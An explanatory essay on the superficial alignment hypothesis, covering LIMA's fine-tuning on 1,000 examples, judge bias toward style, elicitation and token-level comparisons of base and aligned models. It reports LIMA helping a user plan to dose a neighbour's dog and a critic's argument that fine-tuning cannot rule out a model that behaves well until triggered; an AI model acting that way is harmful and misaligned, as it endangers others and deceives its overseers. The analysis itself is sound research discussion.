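# The superficial alignment hypothesis: does alignment training change a language model's style but not its knowledge?

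## What the hypothesis says and the terms it needs

The superficial alignment hypothesis is a claim about where an AI assistant's abilities come from. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining, and then train it further to respond helpfully to people, which is called alignment. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the hypothesis and proposed that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when it talks to people. On this view, a pretrained model can already write in many ways, including as a patient expert answering a question, and alignment selects that one.

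"Alignment" here means the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It includes teaching the model to answer requests at all, as well as to refuse dangerous ones.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Repeating this step produces a reply one token at a time (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability. The result is called a base model.

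A base model continues documents, and a request in a document is not always followed by its answer. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, gave the example of asking the company's base model GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might well write more requests of the same kind, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old (Kahn, 2022, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*). That is a reasonable guess if the prompt came from a list of exercises. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, gave a reply that begins "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures" (Axios, 2022, *An AI to follow instructions*).

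Post-training is everything done to the model after pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes two kinds. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good replies to prompts like the one about the moon, and training raises the probability of those replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several of the model's replies, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce replies with a high predicted reward.

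A third kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), came later and replaces the human judgement with a program that checks the answer. No program can check an explanation of the moon landing for a child, so RLVR needs questions whose answers can be checked. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?" The reply "five" scores 1 and a wrong reply scores 0.

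### Next-token probabilities and how far training moves them

Suppose that only three tokens could follow the moon-landing request. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Please" (opens another request) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "People" (opens an answer) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "The" (opens an answer) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the base model writes "Please" and the aligned model writes "People". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the base model begins an answer four times in ten, which its greedy output alone does not show.

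SFT lowers a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the demonstration. If a demonstration opens with "People", the loss on that token is −log₂ 0.3, or 1.74 bits, for the base model and 0.74 bits for the aligned one.

KL divergence measures how far one whole distribution lies from another. With q for the aligned model and p for the base model,

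$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

In the example this is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.6) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1), or about 0.48 bits. Identical distributions give zero. The order matters, since swapping q and p gives 0.55 bits.

A tiny divergence can still change a reply completely. If the two most likely first tokens had probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40 and training swapped them, the KL divergence would be less than a hundredth of a bit, yet greedy decoding would now choose the other token first, and everything after it could differ. "Superficial" is therefore ambiguous, because a small change in the probabilities can produce a large change in behaviour.

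### Checkable answers and judged win rates

Researchers score assistants in two main ways. On a benchmark such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, each problem has one right answer, and a program counts how many the model gets right. For open requests, which have no single right answer, a judge (a person or another language model) compares two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one or calls a tie. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its reply.

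Benchmark accuracy and a judge's preferences can rank models in opposite orders. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on 1,000 general assistant examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics copy solved 46.5% of the GSM8K test, and the general copy solved 14.7%. Yet when GPT-4o judged their replies to the same problems, it preferred the general copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's less than 1% of the time. Using a judge that rewards presentation this heavily will tend to make the hypothesis look right.

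Benchmarks with checkable answers can instead understate a base model's ability. If the checker looks for the answer in a fixed place, a base model that puts the right number somewhere else scores zero, and its first gains from training may come from learning where to put the number. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) treats learning a format as an early, temporary effect, separate from acquiring a capability.

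### The corollary and its forerunner

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if the hypothesis is correct, and alignment is largely about learning style, then "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a base model. They tested this by fine-tuning one on 1,000 examples.

For the corollary, they cite *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), which compared the value of more training examples with that of a larger model. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of the T5 model, from 77 million to 3 billion parameters (weights), on 12 tasks with between 32 and 2,048 examples. On TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without any supporting text, increasing the number of examples from 32 to 2,048 changed the score by less than two points, while increasing the model's size from 250 million to 800 million parameters roughly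 doubled it. More examples improved results on classification, multiple choice and finding an answer in a given passage.

The task format seems to be responsible, because most of the benefit of extra examples disappeared when Kirstain and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions. They illustrate the reason with the capital of Micronesia. A model offered Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir can eliminate the two famous capitals and guess between the other two. Without the options, it can answer only if it has stored the name Palikir. They conjecture that answering strategies such as elimination can be learned from a small or medium training set, "while actual new facts cannot", unless the training and test questions overlap.

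This is decent support for the idea that facts come from pretraining, but weaker support for the idea that a handful of examples is enough. On SQuAD 2, where the answer is in the passage, the 800-million-parameter model scored 39.4% with 32 examples, 70.5% with 512 and 78.9% with 2,048, and was still improving.

### Three claims in one

The hypothesis and its corollary contain three claims, and different observations would count against each.

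1. The pretraining claim: knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining. Evidence against it would be a fact or skill that the post-trained model shows and that nobody can draw out of the base model, however they prompt it and however often they sample.
2. The style claim: alignment changes mainly style and format. Evidence against it would be a change in how often the model is right that persists when the checker accepts an answer in any form.
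3. The few-examples claim: a small training set is enough. Evidence against it would be a score that keeps climbing well past the first thousand examples.

Writers often treat one of these claims as if it implied another. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for instance, summarises the literature by moving from the observation that about 1,000 samples suffice to the suggestion that SFT merely steers style. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a very small training set can change much more than style. Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data.

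A purely stylistic change can also take many examples to learn. A publisher's house style may run to several hundred rules, and ten sample pages would not reveal most of them.

The style claim can also be true when the pretraining claim is false, because alignment is only one part of post-training. For example, a developer might use RLVR to teach a model mathematics that its base model could not do, then fine-tune it on a few hundred dialogues so that it responds like an assistant. The alignment step would change only its style, but the model would not have learned that mathematics in pretraining.

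In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied the opposite case by asking six base models and their post-trained versions whether statements, some of them negated, were true. He also used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to test whether the model represented the truth of a statement. The probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models answered badly, and post-training repaired their answers. The models had what they needed after pretraining, as the pretraining claim says, but a switch from wrong answers to right ones is hard to call a change of style. Post-training can also make answers worse. When Laubrock asked whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, the post-trained models' answers were on average less able to tell the two apart.

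Raghavendra and colleagues also divide the hypothesis into three claims, but they word it more strongly than Zhou and colleagues did. They say a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining, where Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", and that a small number of examples can "saturate" its performance, where the original wording was "sufficiently tune". A result that refutes the stronger version may not refute the original.

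### Knowledge that is stored and knowledge that is usable

The 2023 paper never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a formal replacement based on program length. They note that supporters have cited different kinds of evidence, such as getting good results from little data, few changed weights or a good prompt, while critics took "has the knowledge" to imply that performance should level off quickly.

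"Format" is hard to define because some formats improve a model's reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that training on answers that acknowledge the question before responding to it generally improved performance. They guessed that this format helps the model form a chain of thought, the steps written out before an answer. If writing out steps counts as a format, teaching a format can raise a model's mathematics score.

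"Knowledge" can mean at least two things, including the ability to reproduce a training text and the ability to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) show that a model can have the first without the second. They pretrained small models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people, and tested them on questions about the other half. With one biography per person, the models reproduced the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and changing the fine-tuning settings did not fix this. With five differently worded and reordered biographies per person, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

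Probes suggested why. When the model had seen only a single fixed biography of a person, almost nothing about the employer, for example, could be read from its representation of the name alone. The employer became readable only just before the text mentioned it. With varied biographies, the model linked every attribute to the name, which is all that a question supplies. These are small models trained on artificial data, but fine-tuning could not make knowledge usable if pretraining had stored it badly, so whether the models could use what they knew also depended on pretraining.

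The gap persists in large commercial models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. A fact counts as known only if the model correctly answers four differently phrased questions about it, two of them with the relation reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without thinking first. With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact needs only one success to count as encoded but four to count as known.

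The pretraining claim is fairly likely to hold if "knowledge" means the facts a model has stored. It is much more likely to be false if the word means facts the model can use in its answers, because any training that enables the model to answer with a fact it had already stored would then count as adding knowledge.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model already has, rather than teaching it a new one. A year before the hypothesis had a name, OpenAI said that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so could teach little that was new. The small budget makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, since even a single example can sometimes make a large difference.

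Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make the idea more exact. Much reinforcement learning on language models maximises reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the base model. The best solution multiplies each base probability by a factor that depends on the reward R, and then rescales:

$$q^*(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

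In the three-token example, suppose the reward is 1 for opening an answer and 0 for opening another request, and β is about 0.56. The probability of each token that opens an answer is then multiplied by 6. The base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.6, 1.8 and 0.6, and dividing by their sum gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which matches the aligned column of the table. Because the base probabilities are only multiplied and rescaled, a token that started at zero would stay at zero.

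Real models give almost every sequence at least a tiny probability, so Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as what it can produce in practice, within a finite budget of samples and search. Training that reweights behaviour inside this support is elicitation, and training that enlarges it is creation. The training method alone doesn't determine which of the two occurs. SFT on solutions from a stronger model can pass on behaviour that the weaker one would never have produced, while reinforcement learning under a heavy KL penalty may only amplify what was already common. Accessible support also depends on the budget, since a solution that turns up once in a thousand samples is within reach for someone who draws ten thousand but not for someone who draws ten.

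A model can store knowledge that does not appear in its sampled answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models. On 9% of the questions, a probe of the model's internal activity ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A low score from a base model therefore doesn't by itself show that the model lacks a capability. Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before training. They say the difference matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability.

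Someone can believe in elicitation without accepting the superficial alignment hypothesis. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* favours elicitation but calls the hypothesis wrong, arguing that post-training now does far more than adjust tone and draws out behaviour such as long chains of thought.

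## Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

The few-examples claim is the easiest of the three to test because it needs only a good base model and a small training set. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on exactly 1,000 prompts with replies. They used no reinforcement learning or human rankings. They called the resulting model LIMA, for "less is more for alignment".

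### The data and the training

Three quarters of the examples came from websites. The rest they wrote themselves or took from an existing collection of tasks.

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology questions | 200 |
| Stack Exchange, other questions | 200 |
| wikiHow, how-to articles | 200 |
| Reddit, short fiction written to a given premise | 150 |
| Prompts and replies written by the researchers | 200 |
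| Super-NaturalInstructions, an existing instruction set | 50 |

They wanted varied prompts and replies that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. They took the top answers to highly rated questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but only if the answer had a score of at least 10 and was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long. They excluded answers that were written in the first person or mentioned other answers. In the wikiHow articles, they changed the usual opening, "This article", to "The following answer". They picked the Reddit stories by hand because the most popular comments on Reddit tend to be jokes.

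The set is small, but a great deal of human judgement went into it. Stack Exchange users had ranked the answers by voting before anyone at Meta looked at them.

The 1,000 examples contain about 750,000 tokens, nearly half of them from wikiHow. Training ran for 15 epochs, or passes through the data. Developers normally decide when to stop by watching perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits per token. When perplexity starts to rise on text that the model hasn't trained on, the model is usually memorising its examples. LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange answers rose during training, but so did the quality of its replies as graded by ChatGPT. Evidently a model can get worse at predicting the exact words of good human answers while its own answers are rated more highly. Zhou and colleagues therefore used 50 development prompts to choose a saved copy by hand from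 between the fifth and tenth epochs.

### The comparison with commercial assistants

For the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's replies with those of five other assistants on 300 prompts. The researchers wrote 230 of the prompts and took the other 70 from Reddit. Workers could call a tie if neither reply was significantly better. Alpaca 65B was fine-tuned from the same LLaMA model as LIMA, but on 52,000 examples. The other four assistants were products as they stood in April 2023: OpenAI's DaVinci003 and GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

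The paper's abstract reports that LIMA's replies were equal or preferred to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, to Bard's in 58% and to DaVinci003's in 65%. These figures count ties together with wins. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* (2023), a critique posted to an online forum, separates wins from losses. LIMA beat GPT-4 on only 18% of the prompts and lost on 57%, which leaves 25% as ties.

| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better |
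|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Only the first row compares models with the same base model. LIMA beat Alpaca about two to one with a fiftieth of the data, which is good evidence that the choice of examples can matter more than their number. In the other rows, the models differ from LIMA in both pretraining and alignment. GPT-4 may have won because OpenAI aligned it better or because its base model was much better, and the second explanation would fit the hypothesis. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 may also reflect a difference in pretraining, so it doesn't show that LIMA's fine-tuning works better than RLHF.

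Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's replies. They rated 50% excellent and 38% acceptable, and judged that the other 12% failed to do what the prompt asked. Because 43 of the prompts resembled a training example in format, they added 13 to the seven that did not. Of the replies to these 20 unfamiliar prompts, 45% were excellent and 20% failed. LIMA could write a stand-up routine mocking a Californian power company, although its fine-tuning data contained no comedy routines. It most likely learned to do this during pretraining, but the sample is small and the graders had built the model.

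### Diversity, quality and quantity

*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* used ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time, to find out which properties of the data mattered. These experiments used the smaller LLaMA 7B, and ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of each reply from 1 to 6.

- Diversity: 2,000 Stack Exchange examples on many subjects produced a significantly better model than 2,000 wikiHow examples, whose prompts are all "how to" questions.
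- Quality: removing the filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered the average grade by half a point.
- Quantity: increasing the Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold left the grade flat.

The third result, which people remember best, is narrower than it sounds because all the extra examples came from the same source, so the set grew without becoming much more varied. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the variety of prompts matters more than the number of examples. They found that the 7B model trained more stably with at least 2,000 examples, so the figure of 1,000 applies specifically to the 65B model.

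The grading scale is a bigger problem, because none of its six descriptions mentions whether the answer is true. To earn a 6, a reply had to be organised "by explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". If a model learns to lay out its answers within the first couple of thousand examples, a grader following this scale could report a plateau even if the model's accuracy was still changing. The plateau is decent evidence that presentation is quick to learn, but very weak evidence about knowledge.

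### Thirty dialogues and thirteen refusals

All 1,000 examples were single-turn exchanges. LIMA could still refer back to earlier turns, but in 6 of 10 test conversations it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues, 10 they wrote themselves and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained the model from the start. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% (19 of 42) to 76.1% (35 of 46), and failures fell from 15 to 1. In a smaller trial, six examples with demanding layouts, such as a product page with named sections, were enough for LIMA to write a structured marketing plan, although none of the six was a marketing plan.

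These are the most persuasive results in the paper. It is hard to believe that 30 dialogues taught the model what a conversation is, since its pretraining data included so many interviews, forum threads and plays. More likely, the model learned from them that the user wanted a conversation. But the test covered only ten conversations, and the improvement was in how well the model followed the conversation, which is quite different from knowledge.

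LIMA was less successful at refusing dangerous requests. Its training set had 13 examples in which the assistant declined all or part of a harmful request and explained why. It replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The examples therefore did not reliably teach LIMA when to refuse, even if they taught it the form of a refusal. It tended to fail when the user's intent was implicit. One user planned to slip something that would "look natural" into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, and LIMA recommended a drug and began to explain how to give it. A model can decline to give out a celebrity's home address by recognising little more than the kind of request, but in the dog case it has to infer what the user intends.

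### Objections to the study

The forum critic's main complaint is that Zhou and colleagues reported no benchmarks. He or she searched the whole bibliography for one and found it "very unusual" that a language-model paper had none, when tests of general knowledge, common sense and truthfulness were freely available and cheaper to run than a human study.

One commenter defended the paper by pointing out that MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, measures capability, and that alignment training is very unlikely to raise a model's score on it. That is true of much alignment training, but it is also what the hypothesis predicts. If alignment doesn't change knowledge, LLaMA 65B should score about the same before and after it is fine-tuned into LIMA, and running MMLU would have tested this prediction. Without that test, the paper has no direct measurement of the "knowledge and capabilities"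 that the hypothesis is about.

Another commenter thought human judgement was generally better than benchmarks, which may contain bad questions or ones that leaked into the training data. They also noted that GPT-4 was the best model available at the time, so competing with it at all was an achievement. This seems fair as far as the claim about needing few examples goes, since a thousand examples did produce an assistant that people often liked.

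The critique *MetaAI* also estimates how often LIMA would win if raters could not choose a tie. If the strength of people's preferences follows a bell curve, LIMA would win an estimated 29% of these forced choices against GPT-4 and 54% against DaVinci003. Dropping the ties instead gives 24% and 56%. With either method, LIMA is well behind GPT-4, the best product, and slightly ahead of the older DaVinci003.

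On safety, the critic objected that the researchers had written most of the test prompts themselves and tested only LIMA on the 30 sensitive ones. Without results from Claude or GPT-4 on the same prompts, we can't tell whether LIMA's 80% safety score is good.

The post also makes a more theoretical argument that a small training set could never make a model safe. In the critic's view, a base model imitates a mixture of all the writers in its training text, including malicious ones who behave well until something triggers them. An honest writer and a deceptive one hiding their intentions would both produce a thousand well-behaved replies, so fine-tuning on those replies can't rule out the deceptive writer. RLHF might, because it does more than train the model to predict text.

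A commenter on *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* answered that eliminating harmful replies was never part of the hypothesis. The critic then turned to the corollary, which states that a small set of examples can "sufficiently tune" a model, but conceded that the paper never defines "sufficiently" and that 80% safe replies might count. By then the two were arguing about what share of replies must be safe. A rate of 80% might be enough for a recipe assistant, but another commenter remarked that even 99.7% good replies would be horrifying if one bad reply could be catastrophic.

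Zhou and colleagues write that LIMA "is not as robust as product-grade models", and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can lead to a weak reply. They also found the examples laborious to write and doubted that the method would scale. A study that scores one sampled reply to each ordinary prompt will mostly miss this weakness, and much of what companies pay for in post-training may be removing rare failures.

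### Judges that reward style

An experiment a year later supported the objection that LIMA's graders were really scoring style. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered the replies of a fine-tuned Llama-3 8B model in one respect at a time and had a language model judge them again. Changing one important fact in every reply lowered the model's score by 13%. Making the replies as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

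Feuer and colleagues then compared models fine-tuned on datasets of different sizes, using 19 benchmarks with checkable answers on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. Contrary to Zhou and colleagues, they found that a dataset's size and the diversity of its prompts predicted the results better than how it was curated. More data helped most with instruction following. The only measure that didn't fit the pattern was scored by a language model.

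This is a serious problem for the 16-fold ablation, which relied on a language model's grades, but it isn't decisive, because the datasets came from different groups and differed in many ways besides size. Diversity also mattered here, as it had for LIMA. Models trained on large but narrow datasets did worse than models trained on large general ones, even in the fields the narrow datasets covered.

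Using human raters does not avoid the problem. In the LIMA study, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, nearly as often as the crowd workers agreed with one another (82%). If GPT-4 was rewarding presentation, the crowd workers probably were too.

### ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge

An experiment published in the same month as LIMA shows how much human ratings and factual accuracy can differ. In 2023 many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's replies, and some announced that their models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations that users had shared online. This was about 200 times as much text as LIMA was fine-tuned on.

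Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the models trained on broad conversations did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on topics found in Wikipedia. Adding more conversations didn't improve these results, but using a larger base model did.

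The models had become very good at sounding like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, answering the same prompt again, used a list only 83% of the time. Asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model wrote an overview, a bulleted list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had. But its content was all wrong, while ChatGPT's was nearly all right. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise could easily miss the errors.

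Supporters of the hypothesis can cite these results, since a large amount of fine-tuning changed the model's style but not its knowledge, while using a better base model increased its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues also conclude that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities and that fine-tuning trains the model "to extract its own knowledge".

Critics can also cite this experiment. Its raters did the same job as the raters in the LIMA study and failed to notice a large gap in factual ability, so LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 is compatible with LIMA having far less factual knowledge than GPT-4. The experiment supports the hypothesis, at least for training on general conversation, even though it weakens the best-known evidence for it.

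Another result fits poorly with both. Gudibande and colleagues also had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and fine-tuned the LLaMA models on those instead.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow training closed nearly two thirds of the larger model's gap. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so practice at giving short answers could explain this gain without any new knowledge. A model that has learned to chat may lose points because its answers are longer, and Gudibande and colleagues attribute some of the losses to a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks. We can't tell from the scores whether a model learned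 new facts or got better at presenting facts it already knew. This is only a guess, but I think presentation accounts for most of the gains and losses.

### Small instruction sets since LIMA

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches "the LIMA principle" as a rule for preparing data, and researchers have kept looking for ways to automatically pick a small, good subset from a large pool. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that training on the best 1% of one instruction set produced a better model than training on all of it. But GPT-4 was the judge, so the result is open to the same doubts as LIMA's.

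The most careful test for general instruction data comes from Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. They trained more than 1,000 models from 12 base models of around 7 billion parameters and ten datasets. With three of the base models, they compared random samples of 1,000 and 20,000 examples from the same dataset, and the larger samples brought no consistent gain in accuracy. Most of their tests have checkable answers, so graders' preferences for formatting such as bullet points can't explain the result. For models of this size, this is better evidence than anything in the LIMA paper that a small number of examples is enough.

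These experiments give less support to the idea that the examples must be of exceptional quality. LIMA's dataset gave no substantial gains over 1,000 random examples from Alpaca or from UltraChat, another general dataset. Perplexity did predict success. The more predictable the training text already was to the base model, the more the model tended to improve. This fits the elicitation view fairly well, since training seems to work best when it targets something the model could nearly do already.

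Harada and colleagues appear to disagree with Feuer and colleagues about whether more data helps, but they looked at different ranges. Harada and colleagues' twenty thousand examples came from a single source, while some of the datasets that Feuer and colleagues compared had millions of examples of many kinds. More data may well help only when it includes new kinds of prompt, which a larger sample of the same dataset adds slowly.

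Comparisons between small datasets are also sensitive to training settings. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, compared LIMA's examples with the 1,000 longest ones in Alpaca, a set that takes no curation beyond sorting by length. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on each under 16 combinations of training settings and had GPT-4o compare the results. Which dataset looked better depended on the settings, though the long Alpaca examples were arguably ahead at the best settings they found. Most earlier studies with 1,000 examples had trained for three epochs, but Moon and colleagues got much better models from fifteen, so some reports that a small set falls short may only reflect too little training.

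Hardly any of this work uses a recent model. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (November 2026) selects about 1,350 examples from a pool of 270,000, but tests them on Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, which date from 2023 and 2024. It is not publicly known whether 1,000 examples would turn one of the best base models of 2026 into a good general assistant. If the hypothesis is right, a stronger base model should need fewer examples.

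Developers fine-tune on far more than 1,000 examples. Even nanochat, a small model built for teaching, gets about 1.1 million in the course described by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), though many of those are mathematics and multiple-choice questions repeated several times. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a compact model for robots and other devices that was fine-tuned on several million conversations. Its developers wanted it to use tools and write code as well as chat, but more than a third of the set is general questions and answers. They included that many to show the model a wide range of "response formats and stylistic conventions". That is a lot of data for the part of training that the hypothesis calls superficial, though they may have used far more than they needed.

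## Comparing base and aligned models token by token

Win rates and benchmark scores compare finished replies, so they can't show which words alignment changed. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) instead compared the next-token probabilities of base and aligned models. It found that alignment affected few tokens, and presented this as direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

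### Base rank

The comparison needs an aligned model and the base model that it came from.

1. The aligned model answers a question by greedy decoding.
2. At each position, the base model gets the same question and the answer so far.
3. The researchers sort all possible next tokens by the base model's probabilities and look up the one that the aligned model chose. Its place in the list is its base rank.
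4. They call the position unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is higher.

The base model never writes an answer here. It only rates each next token of an answer that the aligned model has already written.

Suppose an aligned model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with the ten tokens below, which have made-up base ranks.

| Token | Great | question | ! | The | capital | of | Australia | is | Canberra | . |
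|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rank | 38 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Great" is shifted, the exclamation mark is marginal, and the other eight tokens are unshifted. This base model would rarely open with a compliment, but after "Great" it would continue in nearly the same way as the aligned model.

For Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens across 1,000 prompts were unshifted, and 92.2% had a base rank of 3 or better. Lin and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with Vicuna and Mistral-7B with Mistral-Instruct. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct are assistants made by supervised fine-tuning alone. Lin and colleagues give the share of shifted tokens across the three pairs as 5–7% in one place and 5–8% in another. The second range fits better, because the 92.2% figure leaves 7.8% of tokens shifted.

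Many of the shifted tokens were conventional in an assistant's reply, such as greetings ("Hello", "Thank"), the openings of lists ("Here", as in "Here are some") and words that begin a warning or a refusal ("However", "cannot", "sorry"). Tokens that state facts were mostly unshifted. In one answer, these included "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length. Lin and colleagues report that the base model can write such an answer fluently once its reply opens with "Thank you for asking! The".

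The models also differ less as the answer goes on. KL divergence falls, and the probability that the base model gives to the aligned model's token rises, coming close to 1 near the end. After about five tokens, that token's average rank in the base model's predictions is below 5.

This is good evidence for the pretraining claim, at least for simple facts, because a base model that ranks "Chihuahua" first must have learned the fact in pretraining. It is much weaker evidence that alignment changes only style.

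### Reading an answer and writing one

When the base model predicts "Canberra", the aligned model has already written most of the sentence, including the words that commit it to answering the question. That hardly matters for a single fact, but it matters a lot in a mathematics problem, where the hard part is often choosing what to calculate. A model may easily predict the result of 16 − 3 but be unable to work out that the problem calls for subtraction. In an extreme case, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite biographies but rarely answer questions about them.

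The base model's own answer would also diverge from the aligned model's quite early. If 77.7% of tokens are unshifted, the base model's first choice differs at the other 22.3%. If these were spread evenly, the first difference would come at the fourth or fifth token on average, and in practice it should come sooner because the shifts cluster at the start. The procedure can't show what the base model would write after that, because it always gives the base model the aligned model's preceding tokens.

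The two models also receive slightly different prompts. Lin and colleagues explain in an appendix that the aligned model gets its official template, with a system prompt telling it to be helpful, respectful and safe. The base model gets the question under the heading "Query", followed by the heading "Answer". That layout makes clear that an answer comes next, so the comparison leaves out much of the most basic thing alignment teaches, which is to answer the question. The system prompt, by contrast, may inflate the difference, since some of the aligned model's warnings and disclaimers could come from its instructions and not from training.

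The percentages also count every token equally. If the base model in the Australian example had ranked "Great" first but "Canberra" only fourth, behind "Sydney", the score would still be 80% unshifted, 10% marginal and 10% shifted, even though alignment would have corrected a wrong answer. At a rate of 6%, a 150-token answer has nine shifted tokens. Any one of them could decide whether the answer is correct, or whether it is a refusal, since "cannot" is one of the typical shifted words.

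Some differences in token choice are trivial. When asked who created Superman, Llama-2-7B-chat called Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster "comic book artists and writers". Where the chat model chose "artists", the base model preferred "writers" and ranked "artists" third. Either order would have been correct, and the chat model gave the two words nearly equal probabilities, 48% for "artists" and 45% for "writers".

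### Letting the base model write most of the answer

A better test lets the base model write most of the answer and replaces only a few tokens. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) first repeats the base-rank analysis on larger models, including Llama-2-70B and Gemma-2-27B, and finds that a base model is usually uncertain where it disagrees with its aligned version. On GSM8K, Llama-2-70B disagreed with the chat model more than 90% of the time when its top token had a probability below 0.1. Positions where that probability was below 0.5 made up only 11% of the total but included over 80% of the shifted positions.

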